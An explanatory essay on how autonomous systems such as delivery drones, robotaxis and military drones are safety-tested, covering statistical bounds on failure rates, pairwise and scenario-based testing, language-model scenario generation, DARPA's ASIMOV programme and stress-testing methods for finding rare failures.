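The best-known use of this reasoning is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which the RAND research organisation published in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that they are no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

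Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate within 20 per cent. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the vehicles' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

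In 2016 these distances looked out of reach, since Google's cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now driven more than 300 million, according to Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026). El Español reported in October that the company adds about 50 million each quarter (*Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026).

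Waymo's mileage is past 275 million, but that threshold applies only if there are no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 580 million. Someone also has to decide which deaths count, for example when a speeding driver hits a driverless car waiting at a red light. The human fatality rate covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, so it isn't a fair benchmark for taxis in a handful of cities. Waymo's record is still impressive, but the company built up most of those miles while carrying passengers, so they couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to let it start.

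Newer fleets are much further from having enough miles to show that their death rate is as low as that of human drivers. Tesla's robotaxis passed 10 million miles in early December, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total includes supervised driving. If it does, human supervisors may have prevented some crashes. Even if all the miles were unsupervised and free of deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

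In the early 1990s, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not feasibly measure the reliability of software in aircraft controls and similar systems. Designers of such systems aimed for failure probabilities as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be about 114 years.

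As engineers fix the bugs they find, software becomes more reliable, and they can extend the trend to predict how reliable it will become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the goal. Each bug is rarer than the last and takes longer to find, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

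They allowed one exception, for a system that receives only one input a day. If a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. The obstacle is the size of the claim relative to the speed of testing. A claim of one injury per million deliveries is far easier to support than one failure per billion missions, but ordinary trial flights before release still cannot support it.

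### Billions of combinations

The number of different situations a system might meet is also large. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists what can vary for a military system: about ten aspects of the weather, the terrain, nearby vehicles, people and animals, the enemy's actions, and the number and roles of friendly forces. It puts the number of possible combinations at "billions to trillions".

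Even an ordinary system can face too many combinations of conditions to test them all. Suppose the drone company picks 20 factors, such as light, wind, the height of the hedge and the colour of the person's clothes, and allows each only three levels. That gives 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. A simulator running one per second would need about 110 years to finish, and each extra factor would triple the time.

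The rule of three doesn't depend on the number of possible conditions. A sample of 3,000 deliveries gives the same bound whether there are a thousand kinds of garden or a trillion, just as a pollster doesn't need a bigger sample for a bigger country. But the sample has to be random, with each condition turning up as often as it will in use. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, that this requirement is the weak point, because nobody is likely to know those frequencies for an autonomous system, even without an enemy trying to create unusual conditions. If the company flies its trials on dry weekdays near the depot, its sample represents only those conditions.

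In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) collected 12 open questions from staff who test automated driving at a large car company. One was how to handle an infinite number of scenarios. Another, rated among the two most important, was how to argue that testing is complete for an "end-to-end" system, in which machine learning covers the whole path from sensor data to driving. A search for research on that question returned 159 papers, and Song and colleagues judged one of them relevant.

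### What pairwise testing saves and misses

Testers who can't try every combination can use pairwise testing, in which they choose a small set of tests so that each level of each factor appears at least once with each level of every other factor. The 20 factors have 1,710 such pairs of levels. Each test covers 190 of them, one for each pair of factors, so about 20 well-chosen tests can cover them all.

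The saving is enormous, and a smaller example shows what it costs. Take three factors with two levels each: the light, whether the person is moving, and whether there is a hedge beside the landing spot. There are eight combinations, and these four tests cover every pair:

| Light | Person | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Standing still | No |
| Noon | Running | Yes |
| Dusk | Standing still | Yes |
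| Dusk | Running | No |

The tests included a runner at dusk, a runner near a hedge, and a hedge at dusk, but not a child running out from behind a hedge at dusk. If the camera works in poor light or with a late view of the child, but not with both at once, the drone passes all four tests and still hits the child.

Twenty tests of the 20-factor drone can include at most three-quarters of the three-way combinations and a quarter of the four-way ones. Pairwise testing therefore relies on most failures needing only one or two factors to trigger them. This is often a reasonable assumption for ordinary software, where a bug may appear whenever a certain printer is used with a certain file format. It is less safe for a system whose accidents come from several mildly awkward conditions occurring together.

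Pairwise tests also don't directly measure how often harm will happen. The testers chose combinations that differ from one another, rather than sampling them as often as they occur in real gardens, so the rule of three doesn't apply. A single pass may also be luck. If the drone fails to detect one runner in ten at dusk, it will still pass a single test with a runner at dusk nine times out of ten.

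The Department of Defense recommends designed experiments to learn more from each test, and pairwise testing is useful for the same reason. Sparrow and colleagues warn that such designs can't guarantee adequate coverage of a system that responds in complicated ways to small changes. Twenty varied tests will usually find more faults than 20 repeats of the same test, but passing them doesn't show that the injury rate is low.

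### Kinds of event nobody has seen

Pairwise testing covers only the factors somebody has listed. A log of what happened during trials gives some indication of how much the list leaves out.

Suppose the company's engineers log every odd event in the trial flights, such as a dog grabbing the line or a sprinkler starting under the drone, and sort the events into kinds. They have 400 events, and 60 of those are the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, says that the chance that the next odd event will be of a new kind is about

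60 ÷ 400 = 15 per cent

We can see why by removing each of the 400 events from the log in turn and checking whether the other 399 include one of the same kind. In 60 cases they don't, so the removed event would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. If future events come from the same source as past ones, there should be about a 15% chance that the next event is of a new kind.

The company can turn this into a rate per delivery. If the 400 events came from 20,000 deliveries, a new kind of event now occurs about three times per 1,000 deliveries. The rate will fall as the log grows. But if it stayed the same for a million deliveries, there would be 3,000 events of kinds the engineers had never seen, and the company could accept an injury from only one of them.

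The engineers can't tell from the estimate what the new kinds of event will be or whether they will be dangerous. Most may be harmless. The estimate also depends on how finely they sort events. Counting each dog breed as a separate kind, for example, will produce more unique events in the log than counting all dogs as one kind. They should sort events by how they affect the drone, so a dog that pulls the line and a dog asleep on the lawn belong in different kinds. If the sorting rules stay fixed, I would trust a change in the estimate over several months of trials more than any single value.

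### Software updates and new places

All these calculations assume that the drone and its surroundings stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), says the RAND argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used".

Few companies go eight years without updating their software. If the drone company makes 1,000 deliveries a day and updates the detector every month, each version makes about 30,000 deliveries. No version's own record could support a bound lower than one injury in 10,000, which is a hundred times the target. If an update only changes the colour of a warning light, discarding all the earlier evidence would be too strict. But an update that makes the drone ignore garden hoses might also make it ignore a child's arm, and the old record can't show whether it has. The carmaker's staff also asked Song and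 colleagues how to build safety evidence they could reuse across rapid updates.

Some systems keep learning during use, so they change even without an update. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers would then have to find out how it behaves on other brown ground, because their earlier results cover only its behavior before it learned this.

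A new place can weaken the evidence just as much. If the drone moves from private lawns to the shared courtyards of apartment blocks, people may walk under the parcel in one delivery in 100 instead of one in 1,000. The same drone with the same software would then injure ten times as many people. Users also find new purposes for equipment. The Department of Defense recounts that American forces began using the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, against moving vehicles.

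### What prior evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the number of harmless tests. But the company may also have analysed the design, tested the winch and camera separately, and flown an earlier version for years. Bayesian methods can include such evidence. The tester starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible harm rates, and revises it as results come in.

The danger is that the result may depend almost entirely on the prior. In one convenient form, the prior acts like adding m imaginary harmless deliveries to the n real ones, and the upper bound becomes about 3/(m + n). To reach a bound of one in a million after 3,000 real deliveries, the tester needs a prior worth 2,997,000 imaginary ones, which would give almost the same bound if the drone had never flown.

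Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Littlewood and others helped develop, limits this danger. The tester states only a belief that the evidence can support, and the calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits it. Suppose the engineers can justify 90 per cent confidence that the drone injures at most one person per ten million deliveries. In the least favourable case, the drone has exactly that rate with 90 per cent probability, and otherwise it is only just worse than the target of one per million. After n harmless deliveries, the odds that it meets the target are at least

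(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^(n × (10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷))

For 95 per cent confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 830,000 harmless deliveries. That is a large saving on 3 million. But if the engineers can justify only 50 per cent confidence at the start, they need about 3.3 million, so the prior saves nothing. (The total can exceed 3 million because this method gives a probability that the drone meets the target, which the rule of three does not.)

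Small trials barely change confidence in either case. After 3,000 harmless deliveries, the engineers' 90 per cent confidence rises to 90.02 per cent. If their original confidence was misplaced, those deliveries would be very unlikely to reveal it. The same is true of confidence in an updated version. The earlier version's record can support a prior for the new one, but only if somebody has examined the change and has good reason to think it didn't make the drone worse.

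### Staging the dangerous moment

The company can do much better by changing what it tests. If the exposure E is one in 1,000 and every parcel that keeps coming down with a person underneath hurts someone, the drone meets its target as long as M, the chance that it continues the delivery when a person is underneath, is at most one in 1,000.

By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters in which the drone stops every time give exactly that bound on M. The company doesn't have to wait for them to happen. It can pull a dummy under the parcel 3,000 times, and if the drone never misses, the combined bound is

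1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The 3,000 staged encounters give the same bound as 3 million ordinary deliveries, because someone would walk under the parcel in only about 3,000 of those deliveries. The rest would show only that the drone can lower a parcel onto an empty lawn. At ten minutes each, the staged encounters take 500 hours instead of eight years, and no real person has to stand under the parcel.

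The saving depends on the exposure figure, which the company must also estimate. Suppose observers watched 20,000 deliveries and saw 20 people walk underneath. That is one in 1,000, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be higher. Allowing for uncertainty in both E and M, the company would need about 5,700 staged encounters without a miss to keep 95 per cent confidence in the combined bound. This is nearly twice as many as before, but still far fewer than 3 million. If the drone later moves to the shared courtyards, the company can measure E again and keep its evidence about M, provided people there approach the parcel in much the same way.

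The staged encounters must also resemble real ones, in the right proportions. Suppose all 3,000 used a dummy standing still in daylight, while one real encounter in ten involves a running child whom the drone never detects. The drone could detect every dummy and still hit 100 children per million deliveries. Testers can stage more of the difficult encounters and then weight the results by how often each kind really occurs, a method called importance sampling, but this works only for encounters that somebody has thought to stage.

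## Writing and generating test scenarios

Before the company can pull a dummy under the parcel, someone has to decide where the dummy starts, how fast it moves and what hides it from the camera. "A child runs out from behind a hedge" is a good start, but it lacks the details a simulator or test crew needs to run it.

### From a sentence to a test

Testers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, called functional, logical and concrete in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026). A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range and, ideally, a probability distribution. A concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value.

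| Level | The drone's scenario |
|---|---|
| Functional | A child runs out from behind a hedge while the parcel is coming down |
| Logical | The hedge is 1 to 6 metres from the landing spot. The child starts half a metre behind it and runs at 1 to 4 metres a second. The parcel is up to 8 metres above the ground when she sets off |
| Concrete | The hedge is 2 metres away, the child runs at 3 metres a second and the parcel is 4 metres up |

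Each step in making a scenario more specific can leave out the dangerous cases. If someone sets the minimum hedge distance at three metres, the tests omit every case in which a child runs out too close for the drone to stop in time, and nobody will see the drone fail in those cases.

The concrete scenario in the table is also safer than it looks. The child covers her 2.5 metres in about 0.8 seconds. If the parcel comes down at one metre a second, it is still more than three metres up at that point, and she runs on unharmed. The parcel would have to start about two metres up to be at her head height of 1.2 metres as she arrives. Testers who choose each value separately can easily produce hundreds of runs like this one, which test whether the drone detects the child but not whether it can stop in time.

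### What a scenario language adds

With a scenario language, testers write the logical scenario as a short program, and a computer draws concrete scenarios from it. Scenic, which Daniel Fremont and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a well-known example. Once somebody has defined what a hedge and a child are, the drone's scenario might look roughly like this:

```
height = Range(0, 8)
spot = new LandingSpot at (0, 0)
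hedge = new Hedge at (Range(1, 6), 0)
child = new Child beyond hedge by 0.5 from spot, with speed Range(1, 4)
require 1 < height - (distance from child to spot) / child.speed < 2
```

"Range" makes every value between two limits equally likely. The fourth line puts the child half a metre behind the hedge, as seen from the landing spot, wherever the hedge is, so the testers don't have to work out her coordinates. The last line calculates how high the parcel will be when she arrives and rejects the draw unless that height is between one and two metres. Only about one draw in eight passes, so without this line the parcel would be too high or too low in most scenarios.

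A colleague can review five lines much more easily than 3,000 sets of coordinates. But the last line makes close encounters more common than they are in real gardens, so estimating an injury rate from these runs requires weighting them as in importance sampling.

Scenic and OpenSCENARIO, an industry format, suit roads better than gardens. Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) argue in *AutonomyLens* that such languages fit places with lanes and traffic rules, and that gusts of wind, poor satellite signals and animals are hard to express in them. The drone company would have to write its own definitions of winches, washing lines and dogs, because anything left undefined will not appear in a test.

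### Experts, incident records and systematic variation

An expert list can include accidents that have never happened. Analysts using STPA, for example, can identify the scenario of the child behind the hedge before any child gets hurt. Hodge and colleagues point out that STPA can generate a very large number of scenarios, but few of them are edge cases (rare situations at the limits of the operating domain). Experts will also miss scenarios they can't imagine, such as the parcel bouncing off the trampoline.

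Testers can draw scenarios from incident records, and nobody can object that these are impossible, because they have already happened. But a company with a new drone has hardly any such records. Near misses are more common than injuries, but many leave no trace. If the drone fails to detect a child who runs under the parcel and out again, it logs a normal delivery. The company's records therefore tend to omit the near misses that matter most, unless a customer or a separate camera catches them. Records also seldom include details such as the child's speed, so testers have to guess a range of values for each incident.

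Systematic variation means trying many combinations and values of known scenario elements. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for the planning software in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They found 80 possible transitions between driving situations in its code, for example from following a lane to stopping at a sign. They combined the transitions they could simulate with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles. A program then altered that behaviour, favouring changes that brought the car closer to trouble. In 20,635 tests, they found 520 hazardous behaviours.

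Few experts would have had the patience to write those 20,635 tests by hand. But Kim and colleagues varied no moving road users except other vehicles, so none of the tests could include a child chasing a ball into the road.

### Scenarios written by language models

A language model's training text includes plenty about trampolines, dogs and children's games, so the model may suggest them even if nobody has listed them as factors. Researchers have recently started to connect such models to simulators. (Others use them to write tasks for software agents.)

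AutonomyLens, which Agrawal and colleagues described in April 2026, is a design for such a system. A developer describes in words what to test. A language model drafts a structured scenario with the drone's goal, the surroundings, the other actors and the stresses, then translates it into commands for a particular simulator. After the run, a model compares the drone's log with what was happening around it and proposes further tests. In their example, a drone searching for a missing person in a forested canyon loses track of her near dense foliage as the wind gusts and the satellite signal weakens. The follow-up tests might use stronger gusts, a different path for the person or an earlier loss of signal.

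Varying one condition at a time is a sensible way to find out which ones mattered. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a language model may otherwise offer a neat explanation for a failure with several causes, and they want developers to review everything it proposes. However, they report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that their design finds anything.

Hodge and colleagues, at the University of York, have built a working system that runs on a laptop, and published results in October 2026. They tested a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles around the edge of a circular room, in order, without hitting obstacles. One language model writes the layouts, four at a time because larger batches contained errors. A different model criticises each layout, and the first model revises it. (When a single model did both jobs, it tended to confirm its own choices.)

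The simulator then runs each layout 50 times. If the robot completes 45 runs or fewer, has more than 24 collisions, or visits less than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the program requests similar layouts. Otherwise it requests something unlike the recent ones.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed 82 and 80 per cent of its runs in the two random sets, but it completed fewer in the layouts from the language models and had more collisions. Some of the worst results came from dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point.

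It isn't clear how much of this came from clever design, because the language models usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most allowed, while the random generators often chose far fewer. Random layouts with the same numbers of each would have been a fairer comparison. The language models also covered less of the room, because they tended to place obstacles along the eight main compass directions. Hodge and colleagues suggest using random layouts for coverage and language models for hard cases.

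They did not count how many layouts were valid, realistic or new. Software checked the format of every file, but some layouts still had more than the permitted 10 obstacles. In a small side experiment, they removed the description of the room from the instructions and got oversized obstacles, then removed the description of the robot and got obstacles on its starting point. Realism hardly came up because the room is not a model of any real place. As for novelty, two of the three lowest-scoring layouts were the original and revised versions of the same idea.

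Each of those counts would need its own check. *UAVBench* (2025), a collection of drone flights written by language models, uses a fixed template that limits the values, for example requiring at least 600 simulation steps to exclude trivially short flights. A template can catch broken files and absurd numbers, but a scenario that runs may still not be the one the tester asked for. *AURORA* (2026), a system for generating scenarios with both drones and road traffic, addresses this by measuring each requirement during the run and repairing the scenario if one fails. Without such a check, a request for a child running out from behind a hedge might produce a child standing beside it, and the drone would pass an easier test than the tester intended.

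Suppose a model writes 1,000 scenarios for the delivery drone. Suppose also that 900 of them run, 700 of those match the request, reviewers find 500 of those plausible, and only 80 of those differ from the scenarios the company already had. The company has gained 80 scenarios.

### Scenarios that test judgement about bystanders

A military drone may recognise every bystander correctly and still act badly. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has a programme called ASIMOV that tries to measure this by quantifying the "ethical difficulty" of a military scenario and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The programme doesn't build weapons.

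DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sets out two 12-month phases. Research teams build simulated environments in which they can quickly generate variations of a scenario and make it harder step by step. They might begin with recognising a particular type of combatant, then add more forces, reduce the communications bandwidth, change the rules of engagement or let the enemy use deception. The second phase adds harder cases, such as civilians next to the target, orders that create dilemmas under the law of war, and perfidy, in which fighters pretend to have legal protection, for example by faking a surrender.

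DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks. By the end of the first phase, a benchmark should be able to score 80 per cent of the scenarios that evaluators try and give the correct readiness level in 68 per cent of trials. Both figures rise to 95 per cent in the second phase. But somebody must already know the correct level to check whether a benchmark gives it.

DARPA (2024) named seven contractors that December: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The university is working with Arizona State University on the project "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*. A separate group advises the programme on ethical, legal and social questions.

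DARPA's official programme page, *ASIMOV*, listed no results in January 2026. The most informative published work is probably *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), which DARPA funded and Kitware took part in. The paper doesn't name ASIMOV, but it uses the programme's readiness levels and five ethical principles.

Diller and colleagues use tables to calculate a scenario's difficulty. For recognising vehicles from the air, for example, they rate four factors from 10 to 100: how far the time is from noon, the rain, the fog and the drone's altitude. The scenario's difficulty is the lowest of the four ratings. The rule is meant to be cautious, so that a drone gets no credit for a difficulty that only some of the factors posed. But it also means that a flight at the greatest altitude in the thickest fog, eight hours from noon, scores only 10 if it isn't raining, the same as a low flight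 on a clear day at noon.

In this example, the "ethical difficulty" score reflects how hard it is to see. Users can also change the tables, so two armies could give the same scenario different scores.

Diller and colleagues tried the method on a simulated drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 set-ups at 12 levels of difficulty. The drone was good at recognising both military targets and civilians, and it usually completed its mission. But it did badly at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, and they concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be. Because it did badly even in easy set-ups, this finding is useful even to someone who rejects the difficulty scale. The framework can also replace the drone's camera detections with perfect ones, which helps testers distinguish a failure to notice people from a failure to judge the danger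 to them.

A benchmark also has to combine many measures into a few scores. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose that software weight each measure during simulations according to how much it varies. If casualties are high in every scenario, they argue, casualties should get less weight. That makes some sense for choosing between equally deadly options, but it would be a bad way to decide whether any of them is acceptable. Akay and colleagues also assume that acceptable ethical measures already exist, which critics of ASIMOV doubt.

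Peter Asaro, a philosopher who is vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative". He argued that people learn it over a lifetime, partly by making poor decisions, and not through billions of repetitions as in chess. The magazine also asked whose ethics the programme would use. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, answered that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, has said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

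It may be possible to rank some scenarios roughly by difficulty. Most people would agree that a target with a bystander next to it is harder than the same target alone, and DARPA could measure that agreement by having military lawyers rank scenarios independently. The lawyers would probably disagree about whether five bystanders in plain view are harder than one person who may be a fighter. Fog can be measured in physical units, but there is no agreed unit for comparing these two scenarios, and scoring them from 0 to 100 would hide the disagreement.

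### The UNIDIR compendium

In June 2026 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, a large set of scenarios by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina. It is meant to help governments work out how the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). They can use it to train legal advisers, review weapons or test their policies. The compendium doesn't try to score anything, and it does not endorse the weapons.

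The scenarios take place on land, at sea and in the air, in a war between two invented states, Alpha and Beta, and in a conflict between Alpha and an armed group. Each has a story, a mission, targets, possible uses of an autonomous weapon and a list of legal questions. Users can also change conditions in each scenario, such as the reliability of intelligence or the presence of civilians, by choosing a favourable, adverse or uncertain version of each condition.

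The uncertain version would be a useful addition to the drone company's tests. In the favourable version the garden is empty, and in the adverse version children are playing on the lawn. In the uncertain version the lawn is clear, but the gate is open and a half-full paddling pool is by the shed. A good drone might wait or ask the customer.

Persi Paoli and colleagues deliberately leave out particular weapons, military doctrine and rules of engagement so that each government can add its own. They also draw no legal conclusions. Before using the compendium to pass or fail a weapon, a tester would therefore have to fill in the missing details and get lawyers to say which actions would be acceptable. Users can also work backwards from a scenario to technical requirements, such as how accurately a weapon would have to detect civilians before its use there could be lawful.

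### Checking a set of scenarios

The company needs to check that any set of scenarios covers the operating domain. It can count the scenarios by light, wind, type of garden and kind of person, and look for empty combinations. It can also measure how much of the drone's software the tests exercise. Kim and colleagues' tests reached 84 per cent of the functions in Apollo's planner and 63 per cent of its decision branches. Such figures help testers find code that no scenario has reached, but not code that is missing. If the drone's software has no code for trampolines, the tests could run every line of it without any scenario including a trampoline.

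A large set of scenarios may cover little if it is full of near-duplicates, which testers can find by tracing failures to their causes. Kim and colleagues sorted their 520 hazardous behaviours into 156 distinct cases and then 15 root causes, an average of about 35 behaviours per cause. Testers should report all three numbers, because a planner seems much worse with 520 hazardous behaviours than with 15 root causes, and fixing one fault could remove dozens of failures.

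The scenarios also have to be plausible. A child who runs at 12 metres a second is easy to exclude with a limit on speed. Values that are each possible but can't occur together, such as noon sun and the light level of dusk, are harder to exclude. Impossible events often show up as failures that no design could avoid or that a test crew can't reproduce. The company can stage a sample of its simulated failures with a dummy and ask people who know gardens to review the rest. The reviewers should not reject a scenario merely because it is unusual, since the parcel on the trampoline would have looked far-fetched too.

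Testers should write down the correct outcome before the run, or they will be tempted to accept whatever the drone does. Several actions may be acceptable, so it is often easier to define the unacceptable ones. Kim and colleagues automatically checked whether the car collided, got stuck or failed to complete its trip. The drone company could require the winch to stop before the parcel comes within half a metre of anyone's head. It could also require the delivery to resume once the garden is clear, so that a drone that never delivers fails the test.

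Giving up may also be the correct outcome. One problem Hodge and colleagues list is a gap too narrow for their robot. If there is no other way to the tile, the robot should stop without hitting anything, but a test that counts only completed runs would score that as a failure.

Finally, the company should withhold some scenarios from its developers. If the drone passes 99 per cent of the scenarios they have seen and 90 per cent of comparable ones they haven't, they have probably tuned it to the test. For this reason, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) keeps the test questions in its robot-safety benchmark separate from its training data. The benchmark is also called ASIMOV but is unrelated to DARPA's programme. The company should withhold whole functional scenarios, not just concrete values. If developers have practised on a child running from behind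 a hedge at 3 metres a second, a secret test at 3.1 is almost the same test. The company should also replace the withheld scenarios once the developers have learned what they are.

These checks will not reveal a harm that the scenario writers never thought of, because no scenario in the set tests for it. Such a harm has to be found elsewhere, for example in the log of odd events from trial flights. Any logged event that matches no scenario in the set shows where to add one.

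The company can also estimate how many scenarios are missing by having two teams write lists without talking to each other. Suppose one team lists 60 functional scenarios and the other lists 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it may have found about half of all scenarios, which would put the total at about 100. Together the teams listed 80 different scenarios, so about 20 would be missing. The true number is probably higher, because colleagues with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

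The simulator also has to record harms that nobody expected. If it records only contact between the parcel and a person, a drone that brings down a phone cable will pass the test.

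## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

A simulator can run encounters between the drone and a person much faster than a test crew can stage them. But if the drone stops in time in 9,996 out of 10,000 encounters, almost every random run will show another successful stop. Engineers have several ways to make simulated runs more informative, some for finding failures and others for estimating how often they occur.

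Finding a failure and estimating how often failures happen are separate tasks. A successful search might give the engineers a recording of a child reaching the parcel from a side that the camera can't see. They can then fix the problem, but they can't tell from the recording whether it would happen every week or once in a century. The company needs to know the failure rate before release.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews the systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. It treats searching for failures and estimating how often they occur as separate tasks, and points out that neither gives a guarantee because neither covers every possible scenario. Mathematical proofs can cover every outcome, but only under a set of assumptions.

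Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur both usually require a model of how likely each disturbance is. A disturbance is anything random in the simulation, such as a gust of wind, an error in the camera's measurements or a child's change of direction. For aircraft encounters, researchers built a model from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. To build a similar model, the drone company would need observations from many gardens.

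### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the disturbances and tries to make the system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, gave the program the goal of finding the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

maximise p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T), provided that the run ends in a failure

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t and p(xₜ) is its likelihood. Without the likelihoods, the search could too easily find collisions that no car could avoid, such as when an oncoming driver swerves into the car's lane at the last moment. Engineers learn more from collisions that fairly likely disturbances can cause.

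The program learns by trial and error, from a reward with three parts:

- At each step, it receives log p(x) for the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses points according to how far the system was from failing.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure has the highest total. Suppose a child changes direction at each step with a probability of 1 in 10, and a violent gust has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A collision that requires three changes of direction adds 3 × ln(0.1), or −6.9, to the total. One that requires the gust adds ln(0.0001), or −9.2. If everything else is equal, the program will learn to make the child zigzag. The penalty for distance matters before the program has caused any failures, because it gives a near miss a higher score than a run in which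 the child never came close.

The program can be used without knowledge of how the system works inside. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They searched for the most likely ways for two or three aircraft to nearly collide and passed the results to the developers.

They also created a version that compares two systems by running both through the same disturbances and searching for a case in which one fails and the other doesn't. The drone company could use this after each monthly update to look for cases in which the old detector notices a child and the new one doesn't.

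The program gets the same reward for any failure, however severe, so a parcel that brushes a child's sleeve counts the same as one that fractures her skull. A company that wants to find serious injuries should run a separate search that counts only those as failures.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Adaptive stress testing also tends to settle on one kind of failure, because repeating the likeliest failure it has found earns the best reward. The engineers may fix that one and never hear about the others. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, set a different objective, which is to produce failures of every kind in the proportions in which they would really occur:

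p(x | failure) = p(x) ÷ P(failure) if x leads to a failure, and 0 otherwise

If half of the drone's real misses would involve a hedge and a tenth would involve low sun, the generated ones should too.

To do this, they train a diffusion model, the kind of program that many image generators use. It learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, in this case sequences of disturbances, by removing the noise a little at a time. The method starts with ordinary simulations and records how close each came to a failure. It trains the model on all of them, then uses it to generate disturbances meant to bring the system closer to failing. It simulates those, keeps the most dangerous of all the runs so far, and trains the model again on them. It repeats this until a large enough share of the new runs fail.

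Delecki and colleagues compared the two methods on five problems. In one, they added errors to a simulated lunar lander's measurements and counted any landing outside the pad as a failure. To find out what the true failures looked like, they ran two billion ordinary simulations, which would have taken 520 days on a single processor core. About one landing in 1.8 million failed.

After training, adaptive stress testing made the lander fail in 91 per cent of runs, against 67 per cent for the diffusion model, but it showed far fewer of the different ways the lander could fail. Only 3 per cent of the true failures resembled a stress-test run, while 88 per cent resembled a run from the diffusion model. For a system that stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, these shares were 0.2 and 98 per cent.

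### The trial on a commercial truck planner

These were mostly simple research problems. In July 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Torc Robotics tried both methods on a commercial self-driving truck's planner, the software that chooses its path and speed. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* describes their simulations of another vehicle cutting in front of the truck on a highway. The disturbances were errors in the truck's estimate of where that vehicle was.

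| | Ordinary simulation | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | None | 94.6% | About 3% |
| Average log-probability of the errors | Not applicable | −2,870 | −1,491 |

Ordinary simulation found no failures in 26 hours, so both methods were useful for finding them. The stress test's collisions didn't depend on the exact set-up. When Warner and colleagues made the vehicle cut in five metres closer or farther away, the truck crashed in all 200 runs.

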